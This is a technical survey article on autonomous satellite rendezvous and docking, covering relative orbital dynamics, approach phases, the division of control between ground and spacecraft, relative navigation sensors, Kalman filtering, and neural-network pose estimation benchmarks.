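# Onboard autonomous guidance for satellite rendezvous and docking

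## How one satellite approaches another

Rendezvous means bringing one object in orbit to another. Reesman and Rogers (2018), in *Getting in Your Space*, define it as matching the plane, altitude and phasing (position along the orbit) of the two orbits. Space agencies and companies use it to supply space stations, to inspect, refuel or repair satellites, and to remove debris from orbit. Armed forces use it to look at satellites up close. The satellite that manoeuvres is called the chaser, and the object it approaches, which may be a working satellite or a spent rocket stage, is called the target. Onboard autonomous guidance is the part of this work that the chaser's computer does without commands from the ground. It includes measuring where the target is, calculating burns, avoiding a collision and sometimes grasping the target.

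Neil Armstrong and David Scott made the first docking on 16 March 1966 after flying the rendezvous by hand, according to Fehse's handbook *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft*. The main uncrewed flights were XSS-10 in 2003, XSS-11 and DART in 2005, Orbital Express in 2007, AVANTI in 2016, CPOD in 2022 and ADRAS-J in 2024. Rocket Lab launched the US Space Force's Victus Haze mission in June 2026 (Jewett, 2026, *Rocket Lab Launches Responsive Victus Haze Mission for Space Force*). By early July, one private satellite had intercepted another (Dinner, 2026, *1 private spacecraft intercepts another on Space Force's groundbreaking 'Victus Haze' mission*). Later that summer, two Impulse Space spacecraft came within 650 feet (about 200 m) of each other (Wall, 2026, *2 private spacecraft zoom within 650 feet of each other*).

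### Why a burn aimed at the target misses

If a chaser is 100 m behind its target on the same circular 95-minute orbit, a push of 0.1 m/s towards the target won't bring it there. The same push would close the gap in 17 minutes on a frictionless lake, but in orbit the extra speed carries the chaser up into a larger orbit, which takes longer to complete, so the chaser soon starts to fall back. It gains 43 m on the target in the first 11 minutes, by which time it is also 45 m too high, and it has lost that gain by 19 minutes after the burn. When it comes back down to its starting height, one orbit after the burn, it is 1.8 km behind the target.

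A chaser has to brake to catch a target ahead of it. Braking drops it into a smaller orbit with a shorter period, so it gains on the target, and an equal forward burn one orbit later stops the drift. The textbook chapter *Orbital Rendezvous* analyses the same effect for the International Space Station, where a visiting craft that burns straight at the station drifts upwards, leaves its approach corridor and misses the point it aimed for.

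### The target-centred frame and its equations

All this is easier to follow in a frame that travels with the target and has its origin at the target's centre of mass. The x axis points directly away from the Earth, the y axis points in the direction of flight, and the z axis is at right angles to the orbital plane. The frame turns once per orbit to keep the axes pointing in these directions. Engineers call it the Hill frame or the local-vertical local-horizontal frame, and some textbooks label the axes differently.

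W. H. Clohessy and R. S. Wiltshire published the standard equations of motion in this frame in 1960, building on work that George William Hill had done on the Moon's orbit in 1878. Maier, Cunis and Nguyen (2026), in *Mission-Centric Requirements Analysis of Model Predictive Control in Spacecraft Rendezvous*, use them to design a controller for a debris-removal mission. With the accelerations moved to the left, they read:

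ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + u₁

ÿ = −2nẋ + u₂

z̈ = −n²z + u₃

Here x, y and z are the chaser's position in metres. One dot over a letter means velocity and two dots mean acceleration. The target's mean motion, n, is the angle in radians that it travels along its orbit each second. It equals 2π divided by the orbital period in seconds, or about 0.0011 for a 95-minute orbit. The three u terms are the accelerations from the thrusters.

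The chaser misses because of the term 2nẏ, which accelerates it upwards when it moves forwards. The term −2nẋ accelerates it backwards when it moves upwards, and 3n²x accelerates it further up when it is already above the target's orbit. No term contains y itself, so a chaser displaced along the track has no acceleration returning it. Cross-track motion is a separate oscillation through the orbital plane and back once per orbit.

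With the thrusters off, the solution is an oscillation plus a steady along-track drift. The drift rate is −(6nx₀ + 3ẏ₀), where the subscript 0 marks initial values.

Suppose first that the chaser flies a circular orbit 1 km below the target's, so x₀ is −1,000 m. Relative to the target, a craft on such an orbit moves forwards at 1.5n times the height difference, so ẏ₀ is 1.65 m/s for a 95-minute orbit. The bracket comes to −6.61 + 4.96, or −1.65 m/s, so the chaser drifts forwards at 1.65 m/s and gains about 9.4 km in the 5,700 seconds of one orbit. The gain per orbit is 3π times the height difference, whatever the period.

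If the chaser is on the target's orbit and makes a forward burn with a delta-v, or change of velocity, of 0.1 m/s, then x₀ is zero, the drift rate is −0.3 m/s, and the chaser falls back about 1.7 km per orbit. The drift is proportional to the delta-v, so an error of 1 cm/s in a burn, or in the chaser's estimate of its speed, leads to a position error of 171 m after one orbit.

The drift vanishes when ẏ₀ = −2nx₀. The chaser then follows a closed ellipse, twice as long along the track as it is high. If the ellipse is centred on the target, the chaser circles the target without using propellant. Maier and colleagues build their inspection phase on this path. A chaser can also wait on the target's own orbit, ahead or behind, without using propellant, at least in the ideal case. To hover 100 m below the target, it must thrust continuously to cancel the 3n²x term, which requires about 2 m/s of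 delta-v per orbit.

These equations are approximate because they assume a circular target orbit, a separation that is small compared with the orbit's radius, and no disturbance from air drag, sunlight or the Earth's flattened shape. Iskender and Ling (2026), in *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Elliptical-Orbit Rendezvous Under Mass Uncertainty*, tested the approximation on a chaser that started 0.5 km from its target and drifted freely. On a circular orbit the error was about 7 m. On the markedly elliptical Mars orbit of a sample-return scenario, it reached 8.6 km after one revolution, while the error of a model built for elliptical orbits stayed within 30 m. Most targets in low Earth orbit are on nearly circular orbits, where the simple equations work well at close range.

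### From phasing to departure

Authors divide an approach in different ways and put the boundaries at different ranges, but the order of events is much the same everywhere.

After launch, phasing closes the long gap between the chaser and the target. The chaser flies in a lower orbit in the target's plane, where its shorter period lets it catch up. *Orbital Rendezvous* uses the example of a space station at 350 km. Drag keeps the chaser from going much below 200 km, so the height difference is at most 150 km and the chaser gains at most about 1,400 km per orbit. In the worst case, it has a full lap to make up and phasing takes two days. People or computers on the ground usually run this phase. *Rendezvous Integration Complexities of NASA Human Flight Vehicles* (Goodman and Brazzel, 2009) traces this practice to the Gemini, Apollo and Shuttle programmes, in which ground control had the best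 estimates of both orbits and the spacecraft had too little computing power to calculate the burns.

Close approach begins when the chaser's own sensors pick up the target. From then on, the chaser navigates by its position relative to the target as well as its position above the Earth. ClearSpace-1, a European mission expected to launch in 2028, is to make this change about 30 km behind PROBA-1, the old 94 kg satellite it will remove. The chaser moves between hold points, planned places where it stops until conditions or permission allow it to continue. *Orbital Rendezvous* puts one about 3 km behind the space station.

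The chaser can move between hold points in two ways. After a burn along the track, it drifts to the next point in a looping curve. After a vertical burn, it flies half an ellipse, which near the station takes a velocity change of 0.286 m/s per kilometre to start and the same again to stop. The vertical method needs 4.7 times as much velocity change, but it is safer if the stopping burn fails, because the chaser follows the ellipse back to where it began. On the looping path, it would keep drifting and may hit the target.

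Proximity operations are the controlled manoeuvres from a few kilometres away down to contact. Goodman and Brazzel define their start as the point where separate burns, tens of minutes or hours apart, give way to almost continuous correction. For the Shuttle, that was about 2,000 feet (600 m) from the target. ClearSpace-1 is to circle the old satellite PROBA-1 at 50 to 100 m to study it, move to a hold point 150 m away along its orbit, and then close in while matching its rotation. For the final approach, the chaser needs the target's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the chaser.

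In the final approach the chaser flies a roughly straight line to the target. It would not naturally follow a straight line in this frame, so it has to use propellant to do so. To cover 100 m along the track in 200 seconds, it needs 0.5 m/s forwards and about 0.11 m/s downwards to counter the upward drift. Over the last few metres the downward component falls almost to zero, and the required velocity is close to distance divided by time. *Orbital Rendezvous* nevertheless calls the final approach the most critical part of the mission, because the chaser is now deliberately on a collision course.

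A chaser captures its target by docking or berthing. In docking, the chaser's own momentum drives the two mechanisms together. In berthing, the chaser stops next to the target and a robotic arm connects them. For the space station's arm to catch a craft, the craft must hold its fixture within a sphere roughly 30 cm across for up to two minutes, according to Reesman and Rogers. ClearSpace-1 will close four arms around its target, and its designers have allowed for three attempts.

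When it departs, the chaser has to back away without touching the target again or hitting it with thruster exhaust. It uses the same sensors and techniques as during the approach.

### Navigation, guidance and control

Throughout the approach, the chaser repeats a loop of navigation, guidance and control. Navigation estimates position and velocity from sensor readings. Guidance chooses the path and the burns, and control fires the thrusters to carry them out. New sensor readings then show where the chaser has actually gone.

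The onboard computer recalculates its command more often as the range shrinks. In Iskender and Ling's simulated Mars approach, it does so every 600 seconds between 300 km and the handover at 10 to 30 km, every 300 seconds from there to 100 m, and every 3 seconds within 100 m. Maier and colleagues shorten the interval from 120 seconds to 10 for a different mission with shorter ranges. Slow updates are good enough far out because there is room to correct a mistake on the next cycle.

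Each part of the loop depends on the one before it. If the position estimate is wrong, the chaser will carry out the wrong manoeuvre even when guidance and control both work correctly. Faulty navigation data contributed heavily to the failure of NASA's DART.

Real flight software has more parts than these three. *Adaptive End-to-End Architecture for Autonomous Spacecraft Navigation and Control*, by Kruger, Guffanti and colleagues, describes a design from Stanford's Space Rendezvous Laboratory with four modules. One handles navigation. The control module also plans the burns, so it includes guidance as defined here. A safety module predicts how close the satellites will come to each other. A management module checks for faults and selects which methods are active. For example, it switches methods when a distant target that appears as a dot in the camera comes close enough to show visible edges.

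### Scripts and choices

A computer can run the whole loop and still have very little to decide. Suppose engineers load these steps before launch: advance to 200 m, hold for ten minutes, advance to 20 m at a set speed, and stop. The computer may make thousands of small corrections on the way, each calculated from fresh measurements, but the order of the steps never changes. A chaser can fly a fixed script like this without any contact with the ground.

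Other software chooses between actions. If the camera loses the target, the chaser might wait, back off, switch to another sensor or plan a new route, depending on the propellant left and the distance to the target. The program that chooses and orders these steps is a mission manager. The boundary is not sharp, since a script with enough "if" clauses resembles a simple mission manager. A fair test is to run the same software in two different situations and see whether the chaser takes different actions or, as with a script, changes only the size and timing of its burns.

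The meaning of "autonomous" has shifted over the years. According to Reesman and Rogers, when NASA made autonomous rendezvous a requirement for the Shuttle in 1974, the word meant that the astronauts would work out manoeuvres with little help from the ground. Thirty years later it meant a robotic satellite operating with little or no human involvement.

*Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, by the NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, describes autonomy more exactly by dividing the work into four functions: observing, orienting (making sense of the data), deciding and acting. Each function gets its own score from 1, where the human does everything, to 8, where the computer does everything and the human cannot step in. A chaser might score 8 for observing, because its software processes every image alone, and 3 for acting, because a person has to approve each move. A single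 overall score would hide that difference. "Autonomous" is an imprecise description even of a single piece of software such as Kruger and colleagues' management module, which can switch between modes on its own or follow a plan sent from the ground.

### Why decisions move onboard

Fehse's handbook, *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft*, argues that rendezvous and docking in Earth orbit need not be fully autonomous, and that human help is welcome wherever it makes the system simpler or safer. People are better than software at recognising unforeseen situations. However, the radio links rule out complete control from the ground, so an uncrewed chaser must be able to steer, order its manoeuvres, detect and recover from failures, and dock by itself.

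A ground station can communicate directly with a satellite only while the satellite is above its horizon. For a satellite 500 km up, that is at most about 12 minutes of each 95-minute orbit. Most passes are shorter because the satellite does not go directly overhead, and on many orbits it never comes into view of a given station. More stations fill some of the gaps, and relay satellites can fill most of them at additional cost.

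Commands take longer to arrive when the spacecraft is farther away. A command sent through a relay in geostationary orbit takes at least a quarter of a second, plus the time that the equipment and operators need. A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could steer the last metres of a docking in Mars orbit.

Even with a perfect link, an operator has to see the reading, understand it, decide and send a command, and a loop that runs every 3 seconds leaves little time for that. Proud and colleagues argue that some decisions critical to a vehicle's survival must be made in a split second.

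*Orbital Rendezvous: When is Autonomy Required?* (Geller, 2007) derives formulas, accurate to within 25 per cent, for the closest separation that ground controllers can safely manage. The formulas use four factors that limit ground control: error in the known relative position and velocity, error in carrying out burns, error in the model of the orbital environment, and the time between manoeuvres. The drift rule above illustrates why the time between manoeuvres matters so much. If the ground can correct the path only once per orbit, an unnoticed error of 1 cm/s grows to 171 m, which rules out a hold point 100 m from the target. If a computer corrects the path every 10 seconds, the same error grows to only about 10 cm between corrections.

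Cost also favours onboard planning. In *Autonomous Onboard Risk Mitigation for Spacecraft Proximity Operations*, Sunderland, Takahashi and colleagues describe traditional operations as extremely manual, with people on the ground planning manoeuvres, tracking the satellites and correcting errors. They expect onboard planning to save money and time and to reduce the margin a mission must keep in case it loses contact. They were developing such software for sale, so they had reason to stress its benefits, but the point about margins also follows from the physics.

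### Four arrangements of ground and onboard control

The ground and the onboard computer can share the work in four ways, most easily distinguished by what happens when the ground sends nothing. The right-hand column of the table gives the approximate level of each on Proud and colleagues' scale for acting.

| Arrangement | Who starts the next step | If the ground sends nothing | Level for acting |
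| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ground commands each burn | The ground | The chaser coasts | 1–2 |
| The ground approves at hold points | The computer between hold points, the ground at each one | The chaser waits at the hold point | 3 |
| The ground watches and can abort | The computer | The approach continues | 4–7 |
| No commands can be sent | The computer | The approach continues, and nobody outside can stop it | 8 |

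When ground controllers command each burn, they plan the manoeuvre, check it and transmit it, and the onboard computer does little more than point the chaser and fire the engine. This suits phasing, where hours may pass between burns and coasting is harmless. Close to the target, coasting is safe only if the chaser's current path misses the target.

When hold points require approval, the onboard computer flies the chaser to a hold point and waits there for people to send an authority to proceed, a signal that lets the onboard sequence continue. Orbital Express used these signals and let its operators choose which ones to enforce. This arrangement works well when the communication link breaks, provided that the chaser can stay at the hold point until the link is restored.

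In the third arrangement, ground controllers can intervene only by commanding an abort, a manoeuvre that breaks off the approach and takes the chaser to a safe place. The NASA scale distinguishes a computer that gives people a limited time to veto an action from one that acts and lets them override it afterwards. The difference matters a lot for a burn, because an override can't recover propellant the engine has already used. Controllers can command an abort only while they are receiving telemetry, can send a command, and have time to do both.

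Operators may be unable to send commands to a satellite because of distance, a gap in radio coverage or a design with no way to receive them. In these cases, every safeguard has to be on board before the approach begins.

A satellite's row does not depend on how sophisticated its software is. A simple timed script belongs in the bottom row if the satellite running it cannot receive commands, while a planner that devises its own route may still wait for permission at every hold point. Most missions also change rows as the range closes, because the ground controls phasing and the onboard computer flies the final metres. A supervised chaser that passes out of radio range during an approach moves from the third row to the fourth until the next contact, even though nobody chose the change.

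## Measuring where the target is and how it is turned

A chaser must know where its target is before it can plan a useful burn, and which way the target is facing before it can dock. The difficulty of measuring position and orientation depends mainly on how much the target cooperates. A cooperative target may carry a GPS receiver and a radio, or a set of reflectors in a pattern stored in the chaser's software. An uncooperative target, such as a dead satellite or a spent rocket stage, provides no markers, radio link or position data.

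### Comparing two GPS receivers

A GPS receiver finds its distance from several navigation satellites by timing their signals. Small errors in the satellites' clocks and predicted orbits, and delays in the upper atmosphere, shift the calculated position by several metres. Two receivers a kilometre apart have nearly the same errors, because the signals reach them from the same satellites along almost the same paths. If the target radios its raw measurements to the chaser, the chaser's computer can remove most of the shared error by subtracting one set of measurements from the other.

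For more precision, the receivers also track the radio wave that carries the timing signal. One cycle of that wave is about 19 cm long, and a receiver can measure its place within the cycle to a small fraction of that length. But it can't directly measure how many whole cycles lie between it and the satellite sending the signal. The software first estimates this number as a decimal, then searches for the whole numbers that best fit all the signals together, and accepts them only if they pass a statistical test. Kruger and colleagues put the error in relative position below 5 cm before this search and below 1 cm after it. In the same system, the chaser's own position above the Earth is uncertain by up to 5 m.

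The method stops working if the radio link fails, and it measures the line between two antennas, which doesn't show either craft's orientation. Chasers therefore usually switch to an optical sensor for the last part of the approach.

### Lasers, reflectors and a known pattern

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center developed the Advanced Video Guidance Sensor (AVGS) for this last part. It flew on DART in 2005 and on Orbital Express in 2007, where one satellite repeatedly undocked from another and returned. *Orbital Express Advanced Video Guidance Sensor*, by Howard, Heaton and colleagues, describes how the sensor worked.

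The target carried small corner-cube reflectors, which send light straight back to its source. A filter over each reflector let through laser light with a wavelength of 850 nanometres and blocked light at about 800 nanometres. The sensor took one picture while firing a laser at 850 nanometres and a second while firing another at about 800. Sunlight, glints and the bright Earth looked the same in both pictures, but the reflectors shone only in the first. The software then subtracted the second picture from the first, which left almost nothing but the reflectors.

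Hintze, Cornett and colleagues, in *AVGS, AR&D for Satellites, ISS, the Moon, Mars and Beyond*, describe how the software turned those bright spots into a pose. It found the centre of each spot by averaging the positions of its pixels, weighted by brightness, and then worked out which spot came from which reflector. Three of the four reflectors in each set lay in a plane and the fourth stood on a pole, so when the target tilted, the fourth spot shifted sideways relative to the other three. For the set used at close range, the software calculated the pose from three spots and predicted where the remaining one should appear. The difference between its predicted and actual positions provided a continuous check on distortion in the optics.

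To find the reflector pattern initially, the sensor needed a range estimate accurate to within 25 per cent. It used this estimate to set the laser power and exposure, and to reject spots that were too large or too small. Once it had found the reflectors, it searched only a small window around each spot's last position. It took ten images a second, averaged them in pairs and sent five results a second.

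Accuracy depended strongly on range. The table gives the mission's one-sigma error limits, meaning that about two-thirds of readings had to fall within them.

| Range | Reflector set | Distance error | Bearing error | Pitch and yaw error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 m | Short-range | 12 mm | 0.033° | 0.20° |
| 3–5 m | Short-range | 35 mm | 0.033° | 0.33° |
| 5–10 m | Short-range | 150 mm | 0.035° | 0.70° |
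| 10–30 m | Short-range | 1.5 m | 0.037° | 2.0° |
| 10–30 m | Long-range | 150 mm | 0.027° | 0.70° |
| 30–50 m | Long-range | 400 mm | 0.030° | 1.2° |
| 50–100 m | Long-range | 1.67 m | 0.033° | 2.4° |
| 100–300 m | Long-range | 15 m | 0.035° | 7.0° |

The bearing error hardly changes with range, while the distance error grows more than a thousandfold. The distance error grows because range is calculated from the angle between two reflectors, which is about b/R for reflectors a distance b apart at range R. A small error δθ in that angle produces a distance error of about R²δθ/b, so doubling the range quadruples the distance error. The distance errors allowed for the long-range reflectors fit this formula closely. They are about R²/6,000 metres, where R is the range in metres at the far end of each band. The formula also explains why the mission needed two sets of reflectors. The short-range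 reflectors sat close together, which made b small, and at 30 m their distance error was ten times that of the widely spaced set.

In ground tests at distances up to 100 m, the sensor did better than the table required. In orbit, it tracked the short-range set of reflectors out to 32–34 m as the chaser departed, and typically tracked the long-range set to 100 or 110 m. Its longest tracking distance was 150 m, when it picked up the reflectors on an unplanned return after faults had left the two satellites kilometres apart. It then served as the main sensor all the way to docking.

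Howard and colleagues at NASA present that distance, 150 m, as well beyond the 120 m the mission had planned for. In a companion paper also titled *Orbital Express Advanced Video Guidance Sensor*, Pinson, Howard and Heaton compare it with a 200 m requirement and blame the shortfall on testing. Laboratory tests had stopped at 100 m, so the team had to extrapolate the laser and camera settings for longer ranges. Pinson and colleagues add that nearly every new ground test revealed a previously unknown problem, including flaws in the optics that made the sensor lose its target at 25 to 30 m until the team adjusted the settings.

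The flight gave only a limited check on accuracy, because nothing else on board measured the true position well enough. The true position was fixed only while the satellites were docked, and fifteen readings taken then scattered by about a tenth of the allowed error. For free flight, the best evidence is that measurements from the two reflector sets matched between about 9 and 32 m, where the sensor could detect both.

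### How a Kalman filter weighs prediction against measurement

Any single reading may be wrong, late or missing, so a chaser steers by combining readings with a prediction. It usually does this with a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of position and velocity and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty.

Suppose the equations of orbital motion predict that the target is 100 m away, with an uncertainty of 2 m. The sensor then reads 103 m, with an uncertainty of 1 m. The filter squares both uncertainties and gives the measurement a weight of

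K = 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

The filter moves its estimate 0.8 of the way from the prediction to the measurement, to 102.4 m. The new uncertainty is 0.9 m, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement, because the two are independent evidence. The filter then predicts the next position from the equations of motion. The uncertainty grows during this step because the burns and the model are never perfect, and the next measurement reduces it again.

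The same calculation improves the velocity estimate, even if the sensor measures only position. If the target is repeatedly measured slightly farther away than predicted, the chaser is probably closing more slowly than the filter estimated, so the filter corrects the speed as well. When readings stop, the filter can continue using predictions alone, with the uncertainty rising until readings resume.

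The estimate depends heavily on the uncertainty figures. If the filter's own uncertainty is set too low, K falls towards zero and good readings have almost no effect, so the estimate can drift away from the truth while appearing precise. If the sensor's uncertainty is set too low, the estimate jumps about with every bad reading. Wrong filter settings contributed to DART's collision with its target. Kruger and colleagues' filter adjusts some of these figures in flight by comparing its predictions with the sensor readings that follow. It is an "unscented" Kalman filter, which runs a small set of sample states through the full equations of motion, whereas simpler versions approximate curved motion with straight lines.

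### Direction without distance

A camera is usually the first sensor to detect an uncooperative target, which looks like a dot among the stars from many kilometres away. The camera can measure the dot's direction very precisely, with an error below 35 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) according to Kruger and colleagues. But the dot has no visible size, so a single picture can't be used to work out the target's distance.

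Under the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a chaser drifting with its thrusters off cannot determine its distance to the target from the target's direction alone, even with days of pictures. Without thrust, every term in the equations is a constant multiplied by a position or a velocity, so if a path satisfies them, a path twice as large in every direction does too. A target 1 km away tracing a small loop would therefore appear in the same direction at every moment as a target 2 km away tracing a loop twice the size.

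A burn removes the ambiguity. If the chaser fires its thrusters and some minutes later is 20 m to one side of where it would otherwise have been, a target 1 km away appears 1.1° from its expected direction, and one 2 km away appears 0.57° from it. Dividing the known displacement by the change of angle in radians gives the distance. This is less accurate at longer range. A camera error of 35 arcseconds produces a distance error of about 1 per cent at 1 km and 17 per cent at 20 km. An error in the burn also affects the result, so if the chaser moved 5 per cent farther than planned, the calculated distance will be about 5 per cent too small.

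The orbital motion can also supply the distance without a burn, because the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations are only approximate. Real orbits curve around the Earth, so a loop twice the size isn't an exact copy of the smaller one, and the directions to the target begin to differ slightly over an orbit or two. Kruger and colleagues' software collects 50 to 200 directions in that time and tries a series of assumed distances. For each distance, it finds the relative orbit that best fits the directions, then keeps the distance with the smallest leftover error. The first answer is within 20 per cent of the true distance, and a Kalman filter reduces the error to about 2 per cent as more pictures arrive. At 10 km, that is 200 m along the line of sight, whereas the sideways error from the camera is less than 2 m. NASA's Starling mission, four small satellites launched in 2023, carried this method into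 orbit for testing. If two satellites watch the same target and share their directions by radio, they can find its distance much more directly by triangulation.

Between appearing as a dot and as a recognisable satellite, the target covers too many pixels for the software to find its exact centre, but too few to show how it is turned. Kruger and colleagues use a narrow-angle and a wide-angle camera to cover this gap. The target becomes a visible shape in the narrow view while it is still a dot in the wide one, so for a while the chaser can use both methods at once.

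### From a picture to a pose

Close to the target, a chaser can measure distance with lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, but lidar is heavy and uses a lot of power. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) gives a listed mass of 12 to 15 kg and a power draw of about 71 watts for the lidar on MEV-1, a commercial servicing craft that docked with a communications satellite. A pair of cameras can measure depth as human eyes do, but only if they sit far apart, and a small satellite has no room for that. Much of the research therefore focuses on estimating the whole pose from one camera, using a neural network and a 3D model of the target.

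*Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (Park and D'Amico, 2024) describes the usual sequence. The software first finds the target in the image, using either the filter's current estimate or a separate network, and crops the image around it. Cropping preserves detail because networks take small inputs, and shrinking a whole image from 1,920 by 1,200 pixels to 224 by 224 would remove most of the detail of a distant satellite.

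Second, a network locates keypoints, chosen spots on the target such as the corners of its body and the tips of its antennas. For each keypoint, it produces a heatmap, an image that is brightest where the keypoint probably lies. The narrower the bright area, the more certain the location. A corner in shadow, for example, may produce a wide one.

The third step is geometry, with no learning involved. The 3D model gives the position P of each keypoint on the target. If the target has orientation R and position t relative to the camera, then the keypoint's position in front of the camera is

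(X, Y, Z) = R·P + t

and it appears in the image at f·X/Z across and f·Y/Z up, where f is the focal length in pixels. Finding the R and t that put all the keypoints as close as possible to where the network saw them is the perspective-n-point problem. The pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, and every keypoint supplies two equations. Three keypoints can leave up to four possible answers, so programs use more and discard any that clearly disagree with the rest. This step recovers the distance because the model fixes the target's true size. If the model were 10 per cent too large, the distance would come out 10 per cent too long.

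Finally, the result goes to a Kalman filter. Some designs pass on the keypoints themselves and use the width of each heatmap peak as the keypoint's uncertainty, so a keypoint in shadow gets less weight. The filter also has to account for delay. On CPOD, a pair of small satellites launched in 2022, the navigation and control software ran once every two seconds, and image processing often took longer than the filter's cycle.

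Other designs replace the second and third steps with one network that outputs the pose directly. This is simpler and doesn't require anyone to choose keypoints, but so far it has been much less accurate than using keypoints with geometry, as two public competitions showed. Some guidance research skips the pose estimate too and trains a network to turn images directly into thruster commands.

### The competitions and the synthetic-to-real gap

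A neural network needs thousands of training images labelled with the correct pose, and hardly any such images exist from orbit, so researchers render them by computer. Stanford University's Space Rendezvous Laboratory built a dataset called SPEED this way and used it in a 2019 competition run with the European Space Agency (ESA). *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (Kisantal, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) reports the results.

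The target was Tango, a small satellite from the PRISMA mission of 2010. Entrants received 12,000 labelled synthetic images and five labelled photographs of a full-size model in the laboratory. The organisers ranked them on 2,998 further synthetic images and separately recorded their scores on 300 photographs. The score for each image was the orientation error in radians plus the ratio of the position error to the target's distance.

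Of the 48 teams, UniAdelaide won with mean errors of 0.41° in orientation and 3.2 cm in position. It used keypoints and perspective-n-point geometry, as did the runner-up, EPFL_cvlab. Among the ten best teams, those using this geometry averaged an orientation error of 1.3°, compared with 9.8° for those whose networks estimated the pose directly. The hardest images showed a small, distant satellite against a cluttered Earth.

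Almost every team did worse on the photographs than on the synthetic images. UniAdelaide's score, where lower is better, rose from 0.0094 to 0.3752, about forty times as high. EPFL_cvlab's rose from 0.0215 to 0.1140, which was the best score on real images. The photographs covered a narrow set of poses at less than 5 m, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but the ranking on synthetic images did not predict the ranking on real ones.

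Researchers call this loss the domain gap. According to *Satellite Pose Estimation Competition 2021*, the results paper of the second contest, a network trained on rendered images fits to features that only those images have. Rendering software also leaves out some subtler lighting effects, as Banker, Wozniak and colleagues (2026) note in a paper on MMEDR-Autonomous, their framework for developing and testing rendezvous software. The camera and the target's surfaces also age in orbit in ways that are hard to model beforehand.

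The second competition, which ran from October 2021 to March 2022, focused on this gap. Its dataset, SPEED+, has about 60,000 synthetic images and 9,531 photographs of a half-scale model of Tango. In the 6,740 "lightbox" photographs, panels imitated the soft light reflected from the Earth. In the 2,791 "sunlamp" photographs, an arc lamp imitated direct sunlight. Entrants could see the photographs but not the correct poses. ESA's *Pose Estimation 2021* (2021) names TangoUnchained as the lightbox winner and lava1302 as the sunlamp winner. Their mean orientation errors in the categories they won were 3.2° and 2.7°, respectively.

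The final lightbox table published by ESA lists 36 teams. Fifteen of them had mean orientation errors of about 100° or more, though several had submitted only one attempt. The organisers' baseline had a mean error of 126°, which is what random guessing would give.

Both winners trained their networks on the unlabelled test photographs. In one technique, a second network learns to tell whether the main network's output came from a synthetic or a real image, and the main network trains until the second can no longer tell. Park and D'Amico object that a real mission couldn't use this approach, because nobody has pictures of the target in orbit until the chaser arrives, and the chaser's computer couldn't then handle the full training set.

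One alternative is to make the synthetic training images so varied that real ones look like another variation. Park and D'Amico (2022), in *Robust multi-task learning and online refinement for spacecraft pose estimation*, added random noise, blur, sun flares and blotted-out patches to imitate deep shadow. They also repainted images in random artistic styles so that the network would rely more on the target's shape than on its surface texture. Without training on any real photographs, their network, SPNv2, had errors of about 8.0° on lightbox and 10.4° on sunlamp. They then had it adjust a few internal settings while processing 4,096 unlabelled photographs, as a chaser might do on arrival. The error fell to about 5.6° in the soft light of lightbox, but only to about 9.8° in the harsh light of sunlamp.

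### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The table compares mean orientation errors on the two sets of photographs. The test conditions varied, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Year | Used real photographs in training | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TangoUnchained | 2022 | Yes, unlabelled | 3.19° | 4.30° |
| lava1302 | 2022 | Yes, unlabelled | 6.66° | 2.73° |
| EagerNet | 2023 | No | 1.75° | 2.66° |
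| SPNv3, larger version | 2024 | No | 2.03° | 3.40° |
| *FastPose-ViT* | 2025 | No | 12.26° | 18.28° |
| Church and Nikolian | 2026 | No | 1.17° | 1.56° |

Methods trained only on synthetic images now outperform the competition winners. Methods that estimate pose directly, without keypoints, are still far less accurate than the best keypoint methods. *FastPose-ViT* (2025), for example, has errors several times as large.

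Church and Nikolian kept the sequence of crop, keypoints and geometry but changed the network. They started from DINOv3, a general vision model from Meta with 840 million parameters, and trained a small set of added weights on the synthetic pictures of Tango. A smaller, unadapted version of DINOv3 got the orientation wrong by more than 30° in 18 per cent of lightbox images and 29 per cent of sunlamp images. A modern but much smaller network did no better than older ones, even with the added weights. The improvement therefore seems to come from size and adaptation together.

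At distances of 2.5 to 9.6 m, the median position error was 2.5 cm in soft light and 3.4 cm in harsh light. An orientation error of 1.2° would misplace a docking port 1 m from the target's centre by another 2 cm. These figures are useful for docking, but the test was easier than a flight. The researchers cropped each image using the target's true position, so the results don't include errors from finding the target in the image. They also chose some settings by looking at results on the test photographs, although the errors were almost the same when they chose the settings on half of the photographs and tested on the other half.

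**Glare and shadow.** The combined system still failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, often because the image was nearly black or washed out by glare. Many of these failures were flips, in which the network confused one side of the nearly symmetrical satellite with the other. The average rate was about one failure in 700 images, but in orbit the failures would probably come in runs, because the same bad light lasts from one picture to the next.

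The network's heatmaps give some warning of flips. In one version of the system, average confidence was about 0.9 on good images and 0.3 to 0.4 on flipped ones. Discarding the least confident 2 per cent of images removed every flip but left occasional gaps in the data, which a Kalman filter can bridge if they are short. The researchers chose that cut-off after seeing the results, so a mission would have to set its own in advance.

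*Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a network designed to separate the effects of lighting from the target's shape. The network outputs the pose directly, and its orientation errors on the photographs are above 11°.

Park and D'Amico designed SPNv3 for limited onboard computers. Its larger version has 86 million parameters, a tenth as many as Church and Nikolian's network, and its smaller version has 23 million. SPNv3 takes at most 40 milliseconds per image on a small graphics processor. Church and Nikolian tested one of their networks on a larger module, from a family that flew in space in 2026. One pass took 134 milliseconds at 32 watts, or 420 milliseconds at 11 watts. Their best result needs twelve passes per image, which would take roughly 1.5 to 5 seconds at those speeds. Kruger and colleagues expect to process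 close-range images about that often, but 32 watts is a lot for a small satellite, and nobody has tested the network on this module under radiation.

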